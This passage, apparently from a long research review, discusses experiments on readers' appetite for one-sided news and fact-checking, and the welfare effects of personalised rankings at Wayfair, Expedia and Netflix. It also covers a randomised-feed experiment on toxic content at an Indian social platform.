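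The calculation is also valid only if the one-sided articles affected demand solely through these two beliefs. People might have expected a one-sided newsletter to be simpler or more entertaining. When Chopra and colleagues replaced agreement in the model with either simplicity or entertainment value, the estimates were mostly insignificant and changed sign between groups of voters. People also rated the newsletter after deciding whether to take it, so those who had just signed up may have called it accurate to justify their choice. A re-estimate that addressed this gave similar weights.

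A more important assumption for feeds is that readers in this model always prefer news slanted further towards their own views, whereas Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers have a preferred amount of slant. Chopra and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people probably see the *Herald* as closer to the centre than they would like. But it means the estimates cannot be used to work out how slanted a feed would have to be before it started to put users off.

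### Whether friendly bias could still look like quality

Readers might also tolerate bias towards their own side because they let the newspaper decide which facts matter. Chopra and colleagues asked 388 other voters why the *Herald* had reported as it did. Of those told about a one-sided article, 54% mentioned political bias and only 2% gave an answer resembling this explanation. This makes the explanation unlikely, but people can report only the motives they are aware of.

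Readers may also not want to admit that they like news that agrees with them. Among people who signed up for the newsletter, those who had learned of a one-sided article were 63% less likely to give unbiased reporting as a reason for signing up. They tended to give generic reasons instead of saying that they liked the slant.

Beliefs about a source's quality can be biased. Thaler (2024) asked people factual questions on politically charged subjects such as crime and climate change, and had them give answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might be truthful or false then told them whether each answer was too high or too low. Because people considered both equally likely, neither message gave them a reason to trust or distrust the source, but they trusted it more when the message suited their politics.

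If the voters in the *Herald* experiments judged accuracy in this way, the model counts some of their wish for agreement as concern for accuracy, and 0.41 is too high. The laboratory results point to the opposite problem. People who wrongly think that a like-minded source is always more useful will tolerate bias towards their own side without enjoying it, and the model will count their mistake as a taste for agreement. Charness and colleagues found that people's choice of adviser had little to do with how useful their own stated beliefs implied it was, so ratings of accuracy may not reveal this kind of mistake.

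### Offering to check the facts

Experiments can prevent readers' guesses about a source's quality from affecting their choices by keeping the articles the same and adding information about their accuracy. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) offered Biden voters a newsletter with the week's top three stories about Biden's economic relief plan from MSNBC, a left-leaning television network. They promised half of these voters that they would check the stories and flag any inaccuracies. A reader who wants only the truth should want the newsletter at least as much with fact-checking as without it.

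The model shows why some readers might not want a fact-checker. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a tax is harmful, and that her favourite site would call it harmful 40% of the time if it were not. She then expects the site to agree with her falsely 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time. A fact-checker would replace those reports with accurate ones that contradict her. If she values being right at α and being agreed with at β, her gain from fact-checking is 0.12 × (α − β), which is negative if she cares more about agreement. A hostile site's errors contradict her, so correcting them gives her both accuracy and agreement.

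The results broadly fit this account. Without fact-checking, 49.7% of people signed up for the MSNBC newsletter. Offering fact-checking raised this by an insignificant 1.4 percentage points. Sign-ups fell by 6.2 points from 59.7% among people who described themselves as "very liberal" and rose by 4.5 points from 45.0% among the rest, although both groups thought fact-checking improved accuracy by similar amounts.

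When the stories came from Fox News, a right-leaning network, the offer raised sign-ups by 10.0 percentage points from 34.3%. The estimated increase was 6.4 points for very liberal people and 9.5 points for the rest, but neither estimate is statistically significant on its own, as this part of the experiment had only 558 people.

The fall among very liberal voters is the best evidence in these studies that some people want news that agrees with them even if it is less accurate. Doubts about MSNBC's accuracy are unlikely to explain the fall, since people who heard about the checking expected, if anything, fewer errors in the underlying stories. But Chopra and colleagues had not planned to split people by strength of ideology, and they dropped the 44% of participants who failed an attention check. When the earlier draft, *The Demand for Fact-Checking* (2021), included those participants, the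 average effect shrank to 0.3 points, but the contrast between the two groups remained. All the participants were Biden voters, and most of those in the less ideological group still called themselves liberal.

Participants also greatly overestimated how often both networks made errors, especially Fox News. They expected errors in 30% of the MSNBC stories and 72% of the Fox stories. Chopra and colleagues checked the stories in their newsletters and found errors in 10% and 11%, respectively. People who avoid the other side's news because they want accurate news may therefore be badly misjudging how accurate it is.

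In an experiment for *Do People Value More Informative News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2020) told some people that *The New York Times* had reported both of the main figures on the Republican healthcare plan, and told others nothing about its coverage. The first group were 3.5 percentage points less likely to want a free article from the newspaper, a fall of 13%. The fall came mainly from people who had expected the newspaper to suppress facts unfavourable to their own party. Some of the difference may have arisen because people who were told nothing were still curious about how the newspaper had covered the plan, but a replication designed to deal with this found a slightly larger fall. The *Herald* study replaced this study and told every participant about the coverage, so its smaller result is safer to rely on.

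### Paying viewers to learn the facts

People normally have little money at stake when they choose news, so they may indulge a taste that they would give up if accuracy were worth more to them. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) tested this on about 1,000 regular viewers of American cable news, half of them Republicans who watched Fox News and half Democrats who watched MSNBC. The viewers had to guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases on some past date, and would win a gift card if they came within 5%. They could watch a clip from one of four programmes on their own network to help them guess. Two of the programmes were "straight news" and two were opinion programmes, in which a host comments on events.

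About 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme, and raising the prize for an accurate guess from $10 to $100 made no difference. Yet straight news programmes were more likely to have covered the statistics, and viewers who chose them guessed more accurately, though those viewers may have been better informed to begin with.

Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that viewers trust opinion programmes for facts. A taste for agreement is a less obvious explanation, because all four programmes came from the viewer's own network and a larger prize should have made viewers less willing to indulge that taste. When asked directly, 70% of Fox viewers and 57% of MSNBC viewers rated an opinion programme at least as likely to contain the answer as either straight news programme. However, these percentages include people who thought the programmes equally informative, and they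 could pick the most entertaining one without expecting to lose money, whatever the prize.

Misplaced trust of this kind can do serious harm. In February 2020 the Fox opinion programme *Hannity* played down COVID-19, while *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, on the same network, warned that it was dangerous. In a survey of Fox viewers aged 55 and over, Bursztyn and colleagues found that *Hannity* viewers took precautions four or five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and that Carlson's viewers took them three or four days earlier. Places where *Hannity* had relatively more viewers later had more cases and deaths. To check whether differences between the audiences explained this, the researchers used variation in how many people happened to have their televisions on when *Hannity* was showing, and found the same pattern. The viewers chose the programme freely, but some of the harm fell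 on the people they infected.

### Newsletters and feeds

People who sign up for a newsletter risk little more than some unwanted messages, so sign-up rates may be a weak guide to what they value. But in a separate test, Chopra and colleagues found that people who signed up for a *New York Times* newsletter were willing to pay 26% more for a year's subscription to the paper than people who did not. Participants might also have tried to please the researchers, but only 4% guessed what the *Herald* experiments were about.

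Participants probably responded more strongly than they would have if the newspaper had been familiar. Chopra and colleagues chose the *Herald* partly because few participants had firm opinions of it, and only 3% had read it in the previous year. One article would probably change a regular viewer's opinion of Fox News much less.

A more basic difference between newsletters and feeds is that a newsletter subscriber makes one deliberate decision about a source, whereas a feed user makes many quick decisions about single posts. The *Herald* participants also saw both figures and knew which one the paper had left out. Nobody tells Maya what the column attacking the tax leaves out. She can see that it agrees with her but not how much accuracy she gives up by reading it, so her clicks are likely to reflect her taste for agreement more than her concern for accuracy. A feed that learns from those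 clicks could give her more slant than she would choose if she knew what each article had left out.

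## What shoppers, viewers and learners gain from personalised recommendations

Personalisation is easier to evaluate when people are choosing something other than news. Shoppers do not choose a dining chair because it confirms their beliefs, and a good ranking is clearly useful when there are thousands of chairs to choose from. The strongest evidence that personalised recommendations make people better off comes from markets like this.

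*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analysed a large randomised experiment at an online retailer that compared personalised rankings with a uniform bestseller ranking. Customers shown personalised rankings searched more and bought more.

A retailer can also use its rankings to steer people towards profitable products, so higher sales alone don't show that customers gained. Donnelly and colleagues inferred a retailer's aims from its rankings and found that the algorithm gave some weight to profitability. They still estimate that personalised rankings increased consumer surplus substantially, and suggest that retailers may serve customers well to keep them.

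Researchers disagree about how profit-driven rankings affect shoppers. Greminger (2022) estimates that rankings designed to maximise revenue can benefit consumers, and leave them only slightly worse off than rankings designed to maximise consumer welfare. In *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, a research paper published by the British government, Human and Jones (2024) found that commercially focused rankings led people to overspend compared with random or consumer-focused ones. Both findings could be right, since the harm depends on how much the ranking favours profit over relevance.

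### Estimating surplus from clicks and purchases

A retailer's records show what customers looked at and bought, but not how much they valued it. Researchers estimate this value with a model of how people search. In the model, a shopper sees each product's picture, price and rating on the ranking page, and has to click to learn the rest. Each click takes some effort, so she keeps clicking only while the improvement she expects is worth it. She then buys the best product she has found or leaves without buying.

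Suppose that a click costs Maya $2 of effort, and that she thinks a chair's details are equally likely to reveal a surplus (its value to her minus its price) of $60 or no surplus. If she has already found a chair with a surplus of z, clicking improves on it by 60 − z half the time. The click is just worth making when 0.5 × (60 − z) = 2, so z = 56. Under a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979, she should work out this figure for every chair, click on the chairs in descending order of it, and stop once the best surplus she has found exceeds the figure for every chair she hasn't clicked on.

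Researchers can't observe the $2 or the $60, so they look for the values that make the recorded clicks and purchases most probable. They use prices to express the answer in money. If cutting a chair's price by $10 attracts as many extra buyers as moving it from twentieth place to fifth, the better position is worth about $10 to a typical shopper.

This calculation goes wrong if prices and positions reflect how good the products are. A competent ranking puts good products at the top, so people would click there even if scrolling took no time or effort. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, deals with this by using an experiment in which the travel agency Expedia listed hotels in random order. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, used experiments at the American furniture retailer Wayfair that moved prices at random by up to 12% in either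 direction. Shoppers may also click on the first hotel because they expect the ranking to put good hotels first. Kaye allows for such expectations, and points out that a model without them would wrongly imply that shoppers have an extreme dislike of searching.

The last step is to simulate the same shoppers' choices under a different ranking. Suppose Maya clicks on one chair in the bestseller ranking and buys it for $30 less than it is worth to her. In the personalised ranking, she clicks on two chairs and buys one for $60 less than it is worth to her. After subtracting $2 per click, her surplus is $28 with the bestseller ranking and $56 with the personalised one, so she is $28 better off with personalisation even though she searches more.

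Korganbekova and Zuber used a model of this kind to estimate what happens when Apple's Safari browser deletes a customer's history after seven days without a visit. They retrained Wayfair's algorithm on seven days of browsing data, which cut its predictive accuracy by nearly half, and simulated what people would then view, click on and buy. Estimated consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18. Price-sensitive shoppers lost the most, because they gave up sooner or settled for something worse.

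All such estimates assume that people buy what is good for them. If a shopper buys a chair on impulse and hates it a week later, the estimate still includes a surplus from that purchase.

### Returned furniture as evidence

Wayfair's records offer some check on that assumption because they include what customers did after their purchases arrived. For two years from January 2020, Korganbekova and Zuber randomly switched off personalised rankings for some of 9 million customers, who saw bestsellers instead. With personalisation on, customers who had clicked only on blue dining chairs would see blue chairs first on their next visit. Customers who kept personalisation were 10% less likely to return what they bought than those shown bestsellers, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category.

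A shopper clicks on a chair based on its picture and price, but decides whether to return it after sitting on it. An algorithm could raise clicks by favouring chairs that look better in photographs than in a dining room, but more people would then return them. Because returning furniture takes trouble, people who do it are probably dissatisfied, but many others keep a chair they mildly dislike and so aren't counted. Return data also exclude people who left without buying.

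People in the personalised group were 1.4% more likely to buy something, so the two groups of buyers were not quite the same. This difference can't explain much of the result, because even if nobody had returned any of the extra purchases, the return rate would have fallen by only about 1.4%. The effect of personalisation may well be larger than 10%, because the estimate includes everyone assigned to personalisation, even first-time visitors, for whom Wayfair had no history to use.

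Korganbekova and Zuber also report that the personalised group scrolled past 83 fewer products, bought two days sooner and left slightly more positive reviews. The group also paid 0.5% more per item. Better matches are a more likely explanation for this than Wayfair steering shoppers towards expensive furniture, because returns fell.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wayfair was also the retailer in the experiment that Donnelly and colleagues analysed. The two studies therefore support each other less than results from two separate shops would. One finds that personalised rankings make people search more, while the other finds that people scroll less and spend 1.1% less time searching. Either could be a benefit. The amount of searching is a poor measure of welfare because people may stop early when they have found what they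 want, or continue because more of the products are worth a look.

### What Netflix viewers would watch without personalisation

Netflix resembles a social media feed more than a furniture shop does, because subscribers pay nothing extra for each programme. Zielnicki and colleagues modelled the choices of about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal is the sum of how well it matches the user's tastes, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and a random term. Each day the user watches the most appealing title or nothing.

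Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's existing taste. The researchers did so by comparing users whom the algorithm classes as similar but who see different recommendations, partly because Netflix includes some at random to learn from the results. They then checked their model against an experiment that showed certain kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

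The table gives the estimated change in engagement if Netflix replaced its current system. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches something on a given day.

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used a decade earlier, describes each user and each title by a short list of numbers and uses these to predict how well they match. It would preserve 8 of the 12 percentage points that the current system gains over a popularity ranking. Much of the benefit of personalisation therefore doesn't depend on the latest technology.

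These losses are small given that about 80% of Netflix viewing comes from recommendations (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*). If the recommendations were worse, people would still find many programmes by searching, or would watch something else.

Zielnicki and colleagues also compare users to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users to whom it does not. Invented numbers close to their results show how they divide up the difference:

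| Chance of watching, per 1,000 users | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 | 3 |
| User whom the algorithm selects | 16 | 30 |

The total difference is 30 − 1 = 29. Selection accounts for 15, because the selected users would be more likely to watch even without a recommendation (16 − 1). Exposure, the effect of showing the title to any user regardless of taste, accounts for 2. Targeting accounts for the remaining 12, because a recommendation adds 14 for the selected users but only 2 for average users. In the actual estimates, selection makes up 51.3% of the difference, targeting 41.9% and exposure 6.8%. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance of watching it, but the chance remains very small.

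Most of what recommendations add therefore comes from showing titles to the right people. The exact share depends on the model's assumption that a recommendation raises a title's appeal equally for everyone. The same increase is more likely to sway someone who is already fairly interested, so this assumption produces some targeting effect almost automatically.

None of this shows how much viewers benefit, and Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, decline to make precise claims about it, partly because the bonus could represent different things. Suppose that watching a film would leave a viewer 1 unit worse off than an early night, counting the trouble of finding it, and that a recommendation adds 2 to the film's appeal, so she watches it. She is 1 better off if the 2 represents trouble saved, but 1 worse off if it only reflects the film's prominence on the screen, even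 though engagement rises equally in both cases.

Even very large experiments on engagement can't settle how much viewers gain from personalised recommendations. In an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, Aridor and colleagues compared a frozen algorithm with one that the company kept improving for 60 days. The improved version increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. Some viewers presumably switched from a hit to something they liked better. Others would have watched nothing under the frozen algorithm and may have only slightly preferred watching to not watching, so the researchers note that viewing can rise while the average match between viewer and title gets worse.

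### Gains that fade

Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, tested personalised recommendations on 7,750 users of Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn English. When they personalised one section of the app, engagement rose by 60% in that section and by 14% across the whole app. The 14% figure is a better measure of how much more the children used Freadom, because the 60% figure includes any time they moved from other sections.

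The gains came mostly in a child's first weeks. The algorithm recommended the best matches first, and the predicted quality of the remaining matches fell sharply as children read more. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the supply of content, rather than the sophistication of the algorithm, comes to limit the gains. A short trial of new users could therefore exaggerate the lasting benefit. But when the company introduced the system more widely, the estimated effect was 2.5 times as large as in the trial. A child who reads more stories has probably had more practice, but the extra engagement doesn't directly measure how much English she has learned.

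### When sellers raise their prices

The main objection to the shopping studies is that sellers may respond to better matching by charging more. Kaye illustrates this with an Elvis-themed hotel. Under an ordinary ranking, all sorts of travellers see the hotel, and it charges $120 a night. A personalised ranking shows it mainly to Elvis fans, who are willing to pay more, so it raises the price to $160 for everyone, which it can do without knowing who each guest is. A fan who values the room at $170 and would have found it anyway now gets a surplus of $10 instead of $50.

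Kaye estimated the size of this effect for Expedia. He modelled how travellers search and how hotels set prices, then simulated replacing Expedia's unpersonalised ranking with each of four systems he trained on increasing amounts of personal data. With prices fixed, personalisation raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion a year. Once hotels adjusted their prices, the most personalised system reduced it by 5%, or about $2 billion. Bookings fell by 4.5%, while hotels' profits rose by 4.9%. Consumers lost 1.9 times as much as hotels gained, so some of their loss was waste rather than a transfer to hotels.

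Minaev, also using Expedia data, found that personalised rankings left consumers $3.1 worse off on average. Consumers saved $1.1 in search costs and gained $0.7 from better matches, but lost $4.9 to higher prices.

Both results come from simulations of one travel site, and the effect could be the opposite elsewhere. For example, if a personalised ranking put two Elvis hotels next to each other, they would have to compete harder for the same guests. Kaye also finds a smaller loss when the model leaves out limits on hotels' capacity, which matter less for goods that sellers can easily restock.

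The Wayfair experiment can't rule out, however, that sellers raise prices in response to personalisation. Sellers didn't set separate prices for the two groups, so any increase would have affected both and not shown up in the comparison. The experiment measures what a customer gains from a better ranking at existing prices. If prices rose, customers as a whole could gain less than that or even lose.

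### What carries over to free feeds

Social media users don't pay for individual posts, so a platform can't charge them more for the ones they like. But if a better ranking makes users less likely to leave, a platform funded by advertising could take back part of the benefit by showing them more advertisements. An experiment that personalised the feed for only some users would miss this effect if the platform set a single advertising level for all users.

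The benefit of matching should carry over to feeds, because they also draw on far more items than anyone could look through. Aridor and colleagues expect their account of Netflix to apply to social media when tastes differ, popular items already reach the right people, and there are enough data to match moderately popular ones. Feeds may also avoid the fading seen on the reading app, since users post new material every day.

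The benefit of personalised recommendations depends on what they are compared with. On Netflix, a quarter of the loss from random recommendations would disappear if the company showed everyone the most popular titles. People also use a social feed less when random posts replace personalised ones, but some of that drop may occur because random posts are bad, and a platform could avoid that part without personalising anything.

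A good match is also harder to define for a post about politics. Maya is the best judge of whether she likes a blue chair, but if she likes a post because it confirms her views, she may be no better off for reading it.

The methods researchers use to study shops can't settle whether personalised feeds benefit users. Individual posts have no prices, so some researchers ask users what they would pay for a better algorithm. Feeds also provide no signal as informative as a product return, because a reader may never discover that an article misled her.

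## An Indian platform replaces personalised feeds with random posts

In February 2023, an Indian social media company replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million users with random posts for Kalra's experiment on how personalisation affects behaviour. A control group of about 6 million kept the usual feed. The claim that users value personalisation is based on how much less the first group then used the app, and the claim that users seek out content that fits their biases is based on what that group did with the toxic posts they still saw.

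Kalra calls the platform TipTop to hide its identity. It has about 200 million monthly users and grew quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020. Influencers make most of the posts and users rarely follow one another, so the algorithm chooses nearly everything a person sees. People mostly look at religious posts and "good morning" greetings, which they forward to friends on WhatsApp. Politics is the least popular genre.

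The analysis covers 231,814 people, of whom 63,041 had random feeds. All used TipTop in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022, before the experiment began, so the results describe fairly active users. They had agreed to such tests in TipTop's terms of service but didn't know they were in one, so they had no reason to change their behaviour for a researcher.

### How the company made feeds random

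Each day, the company drew random preference weights for the treated users from a range around the control group's average, and used these instead of the weights its algorithm had learned.

Suppose there were only two weights, one for devotional posts and one for jokes, and a user's learned weights were 0.9 and 0.1. Devotional posts would always come first. If the average user's weights were both 0.5, the random weights might be 0.48 and 0.55 on Monday, putting jokes first, and 0.53 and 0.46 on Tuesday, putting devotional posts first. Over a month, every treated user would see roughly the same mix, whatever they liked.

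Although the treatment feed was built for the average user, the posts in it had 58% fewer views than the posts in the control group's feeds. Kalra attributes this to the random weights, which did not resemble the tastes of any real user. The treatment therefore took away popular posts as well as posts matched to users' tastes.

### What counts as toxic

Kalra was mainly interested in posts that attack India's Muslim minority. Kalra measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion, and counted any post that scored above 0.2 as toxic.

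The classifier flags many kinds of rudeness. One post that counted as toxic accused a Muslim shopkeeper of making tea with urine, but another called politicians in the state of Bihar thieves, and a third complained that most people care only about cheap onions and tomatoes. A fourth post said that anyone who stays silent while their religion is attacked is already dead. It scored 0.17, too low to count as toxic.

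The result also depends on the toxicity cut-off. *Algorithmic Drivers of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), the plan for the experiment, had set it at 0.3. With the 0.2 cut-off, random feeds reduced the toxic share of the average user's views by about 9%. With 0.3 the reduction was about 5%, and with 0.4 the share rose slightly, from a very low base. Random feeds seem to have removed mildly rude posts more than the worst ones.

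### Less time, fewer shares

The table shows averages per user for the first month, from 10 February to 10 March 2023.

| Measure | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the platform | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
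| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

People with random feeds spent about five fewer minutes a day on TipTop. The data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 20% to 52%. Few people left the platform altogether (3.6% of the treated group and 3.0% of the control group).

Time spent fell by much more than views, so people also spent less time on each post, about 78 seconds instead of 104. They were probably scrolling past more posts that didn't interest them. This fits Kalra's view that the algorithm saves users the effort of searching for what they like.

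Views of toxic posts could have fallen because people used the app less or because their feeds were less toxic. The Oxford Internet Institute's notice for a talk Kalra gave in February 2026, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), repeats the 27% figure and attributes the fall mainly to lower use by people with more interest in toxic posts. The figures in the 2025 paper suggest that the two causes mattered about equally, since total views fell by 14% and the toxic share of views fell by about 14%, from 7.6% to 6.5%. Kalra has since changed the paper's title to match the talk's, and still listed it as a working paper in April 2026.

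### Who used the platform less

Random feeds gave everyone roughly the average amount of toxic content, so some users saw less than they were used to and others saw more. Kalra divided users into fifths by the toxic share of their feeds in December. The table shows how each fifth's behaviour changed compared with similar users who kept their personalised feeds.

| Earlier toxic exposure | Toxic posts viewed | All posts viewed | Time spent | Toxic posts shared |
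|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +35% | 0% | −25% | +3% |
| Second | +5% | −6% | −31% | −9% |
| Middle | −24% | −17% | −46% | −16% |
| Fourth | −33% | −14% | −46% | −27% |
| Highest fifth | −49% | −23% | −28% | −34% |

The fifth of users who had seen the most toxic posts saw half as many as before and cut their total viewing the most. The fifth who had seen the fewest saw a third more, but the number of toxic posts they shared rose by only 3%, which is well within the margin of error.

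Kalra concludes from the number of posts viewed that users with extreme tastes disengaged most. But time spent on the app fell nearly as much in the lowest fifth (25%) as in the highest (28%), even though the lowest fifth viewed as many posts as before. The estimates for the middle and fourth groups are too imprecise to rank. All five groups seem to have found the random feed less absorbing, including people who had previously seen few toxic posts. This is unsurprising, because more than nine in ten of the posts people saw weren't toxic, and much of what users missed was probably better-matched greetings, prayers and jokes.

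Kalra surveyed 8,387 users at the end of the experiment, mostly by telephone. Treated users with high earlier exposure to toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms than similar users in the control group, a pattern that did not appear among users with low exposure. The difference is only suggestive (p = 0.06), and people are not very good at recalling how long they spend on apps. But if it is real, some of the toxic content that people stopped seeing on TipTop may have reached them through another app.

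The survey detected no change in political attitudes, and Kalra can rule out changes of 5 percentage points or more. However, the reported questions concern wealth redistribution and affirmative action, so they are a poor test of whether anti-Muslim posts make people more hostile to Muslims.

### A model of taste and exposure

Users' sharing of toxic posts fell by less than their viewing of them. Kalra explains this with a model in which people want to share posts that suit their own tastes and seem acceptable to others like them. In the model, people judge what is acceptable from their feeds.

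Let p be the toxic share a user would choose by taste alone, and q the toxic share of what the user sees. The user chooses s, the toxic share of the posts they pass on, to make this penalty as small as possible:

(1 − θ)(ln s − ln p)² + θ(ln s − ln q)².

The first term is the discomfort of departing from one's own taste, and the second is the discomfort of departing from what seems normal. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln s = θ ln q + (1 − θ) ln p, or

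s = q^θ × p^(1 − θ).

Kalra estimates that θ, the feed's weight in determining the mix of posts a person shares, is 0.16, so taste has a weight of 0.84. A θ of 0 would mean the feed had no influence on that mix, and a θ of 1 would mean people shared the same mix they were shown.

Suppose a user's taste and feed are both 10% toxic, and the platform halves the feed's toxic share to 5%. The toxic share of what the user passes on then falls only from 10% to about 9% (0.05^0.16 × 0.10^0.84 = 0.0895).

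Estimating θ is hard because all the treated users saw roughly the same mix. Kalra therefore compared users by how much their feeds had changed. A feed that was 15% toxic in December changed much more than one that was 8% toxic. For every extra 10 percentage points of toxic content in the earlier feed, the toxic share of what people passed on fell by about 1.6 points more, which gives the figure of 0.16. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.27, so the feed's influence over one month was probably modest, but its exact size is uncertain.

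Even 0.16 could be too high. Some people share an unusual number of toxic posts one month, perhaps during a local dispute, and go back to normal the next. In the model, sharing habits carry over fully unless the feed changes, which would give a coefficient of 1. Kalra estimates 0.82 for the control group, whose feeds had not changed. The two regressions aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that part of the fall among treated users might have happened anyway.

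The weight on taste is harder to interpret. In the model, people view the most posts when their feed matches their taste, so a platform that maximises views gives each person exactly the share of toxic posts they want. This lets Kalra infer taste from behaviour in December. But if an algorithm learns that people stop to look at insults they dislike, it will show them more insults, and the model will treat this as a taste for insults. Months of personalised feeds may also have shaped what people like, and one month of random posts can show that habits change slowly but not how they formed.

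### Mixing random and personalised posts

Random feeds made things worse for people who had seen few toxic posts, so Kalra used the model to simulate changing the feeds only of users with above-average exposure. TipTop would not run such a test because it did not want to appear politically partisan. In the simulation, randomising 60% of these users' feeds reduced toxic sharing mainly by changing the mix of posts they shared. Randomising 80% or more reduced it further, but more of the reduction came from people using the app less.

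An example with invented numbers shows why a partial mix might be attractive. Suppose a user's feed and taste are both 12% toxic and the average feed is 7% toxic. Replacing 60% of the user's posts with average ones makes the feed 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 12 = 9% toxic, and replacing all of them makes it 7%. By the formula above, the toxic share of what the user passes on falls to 11.5% with the partial mix and 11.0% with the full one. In the model, lost views are proportional to (ln q − ln p)², which is 0.08 for the partial mix and 0.29 for the full one. The partial mix therefore produces about half the change in sharing with less than a third of the lost views.

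This calculation assumes that users care only about how far the toxic share of their feed is from the share they prefer. It ignores that a random post can also be dull, irrelevant or about a god the user doesn't worship, so it could easily understate how many people would stop using a feed that was 60% random.

A platform would have commercial reasons to resist either policy. Kalra estimates that random feeds for everyone would have cost TipTop about 4 million rupees (roughly $48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. The experiment can't show how creators would respond to such a change, because it affected only 1% of users and so gave creators no reason to alter what they posted. They might do so if the algorithm stopped promoting posts that hold attention.

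### Whether users valued what they lost

People used TipTop less without personalisation, so most of them probably preferred the personalised feed to the random one. This doesn't show that they valued personalisation itself, because the treated users also lost the popular posts that an unpersonalised ranking could have given them. As on Netflix, use probably fell partly because the random alternative was so bad.

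Studies on other platforms have tested less drastic changes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's ranking with a chronological feed and still found that engagement was higher with the algorithm. Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) reduced toxic content in Bluesky feeds without spoiling people's enjoyment. A random feed is useful for studying demand because what users see doesn't depend on what they like, but few companies would offer one as a product.

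How much use falls also depends on what alternatives people have. Kalra suggests that people who came to TipTop for greetings kept viewing posts because other Indian platforms offer little that is easy to forward on WhatsApp, whereas people interested in politics could find it elsewhere. Viewing could therefore fall most among the people who lost the least. For example, a user who switches to another app she likes almost as much would lose very little, even though her use of TipTop would collapse. Use would hardly change for someone who puts up with a much worse feed because he has nowhere else to get his morning greetings.

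In the 2023 plan, Kalra also suggested that heavy use might reflect habit or poor self-control rather than consumer surplus. People who regret the time they spend on social media might have benefited from spending five minutes less a day on TipTop.

### Whether users sought out toxic posts

The treatment group used TipTop's search box more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of the posts people viewed and 0.004% of those they shared. Searching therefore can't explain the results. If people sought out toxic posts, they did so mainly by picking them out of the feed.

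People shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. The average of individual users' sharing rates for these posts rose by 18%. Across all toxic views taken together, the rate rose by about 10%, from 2.5% to 2.8%. Over the same period, the rate for all other posts fell by a quarter, from 7.9% to 5.9%.

That contrast suggests a persistent demand for toxic posts, but it could arise without anyone looking harder for them. Suppose a man forwards one toxic post a month. If his feed contains 40 toxic posts that month, his sharing rate is 2.5%. If it contains 20 and he still forwards one, his rate doubles to 5%. People in the highest fifth behaved partly like this, since they saw half as many toxic posts but shared only a third fewer.

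The results are also only indirect evidence about bias. Kalra did not compare the posts users chose with political views measured before the experiment. A person with a toxic feed might be prejudiced or might enjoy insults aimed at politicians of every party, and someone who forwards a hateful post may be condemning it. Most of the toxic political posts are anti-Muslim, and when the analysis covers only political posts, toxic viewing and sharing still fall most in the highest fifth. This makes prejudice a plausible part of the explanation, but it doesn't show that people were choosing like-minded content.

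### The missing answers on money and well-being

To measure more directly how much users valued personalisation, Kalra planned to offer them a series of choices between keeping their "new" feed for a year and going back to the old one, with a payment of up to 600 rupees for choosing one or the other. The company would carry out one of the choices for users chosen by lottery, so that people had a reason to answer honestly. A treated user who refused 50 rupees to keep the random feed but accepted 100 would have valued the return of personalisation at between 50 and 100 rupees a year.

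The planned survey also covered how happy, anxious and depressed people felt, how well they slept, and how hard they found it to stop using the app. *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), the trial's public registration, listed well-being, mental health and digital addiction among the primary outcomes.

The 2025 paper reports no results for these measures. Kalra writes that the survey collected mental health data at the end of the 11-month experiment, but leaves them for future research. The paper gives no valuations in rupees, and the public registration, dated February 2023, contains no results. Too few people may have answered, since the first survey, sent over WhatsApp, had a low response rate despite generous incentives. Even a modest number of valuations would help show whether the people who cut their use most also most wanted their old feeds back.

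## Chronological, filtered and re-ranked feeds on Facebook, Instagram, X and Bluesky

Platforms used chronological feeds before they introduced ranking, so these are a more realistic alternative to personalised feeds than the Indian platform's random posts. Researchers have also tested smaller changes, keeping a platform's ranking but hiding certain posts or moving them up or down. These trials help to separate the appeal of personalisation in general from the appeal of particular posts, such as political or toxic ones.

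### Switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

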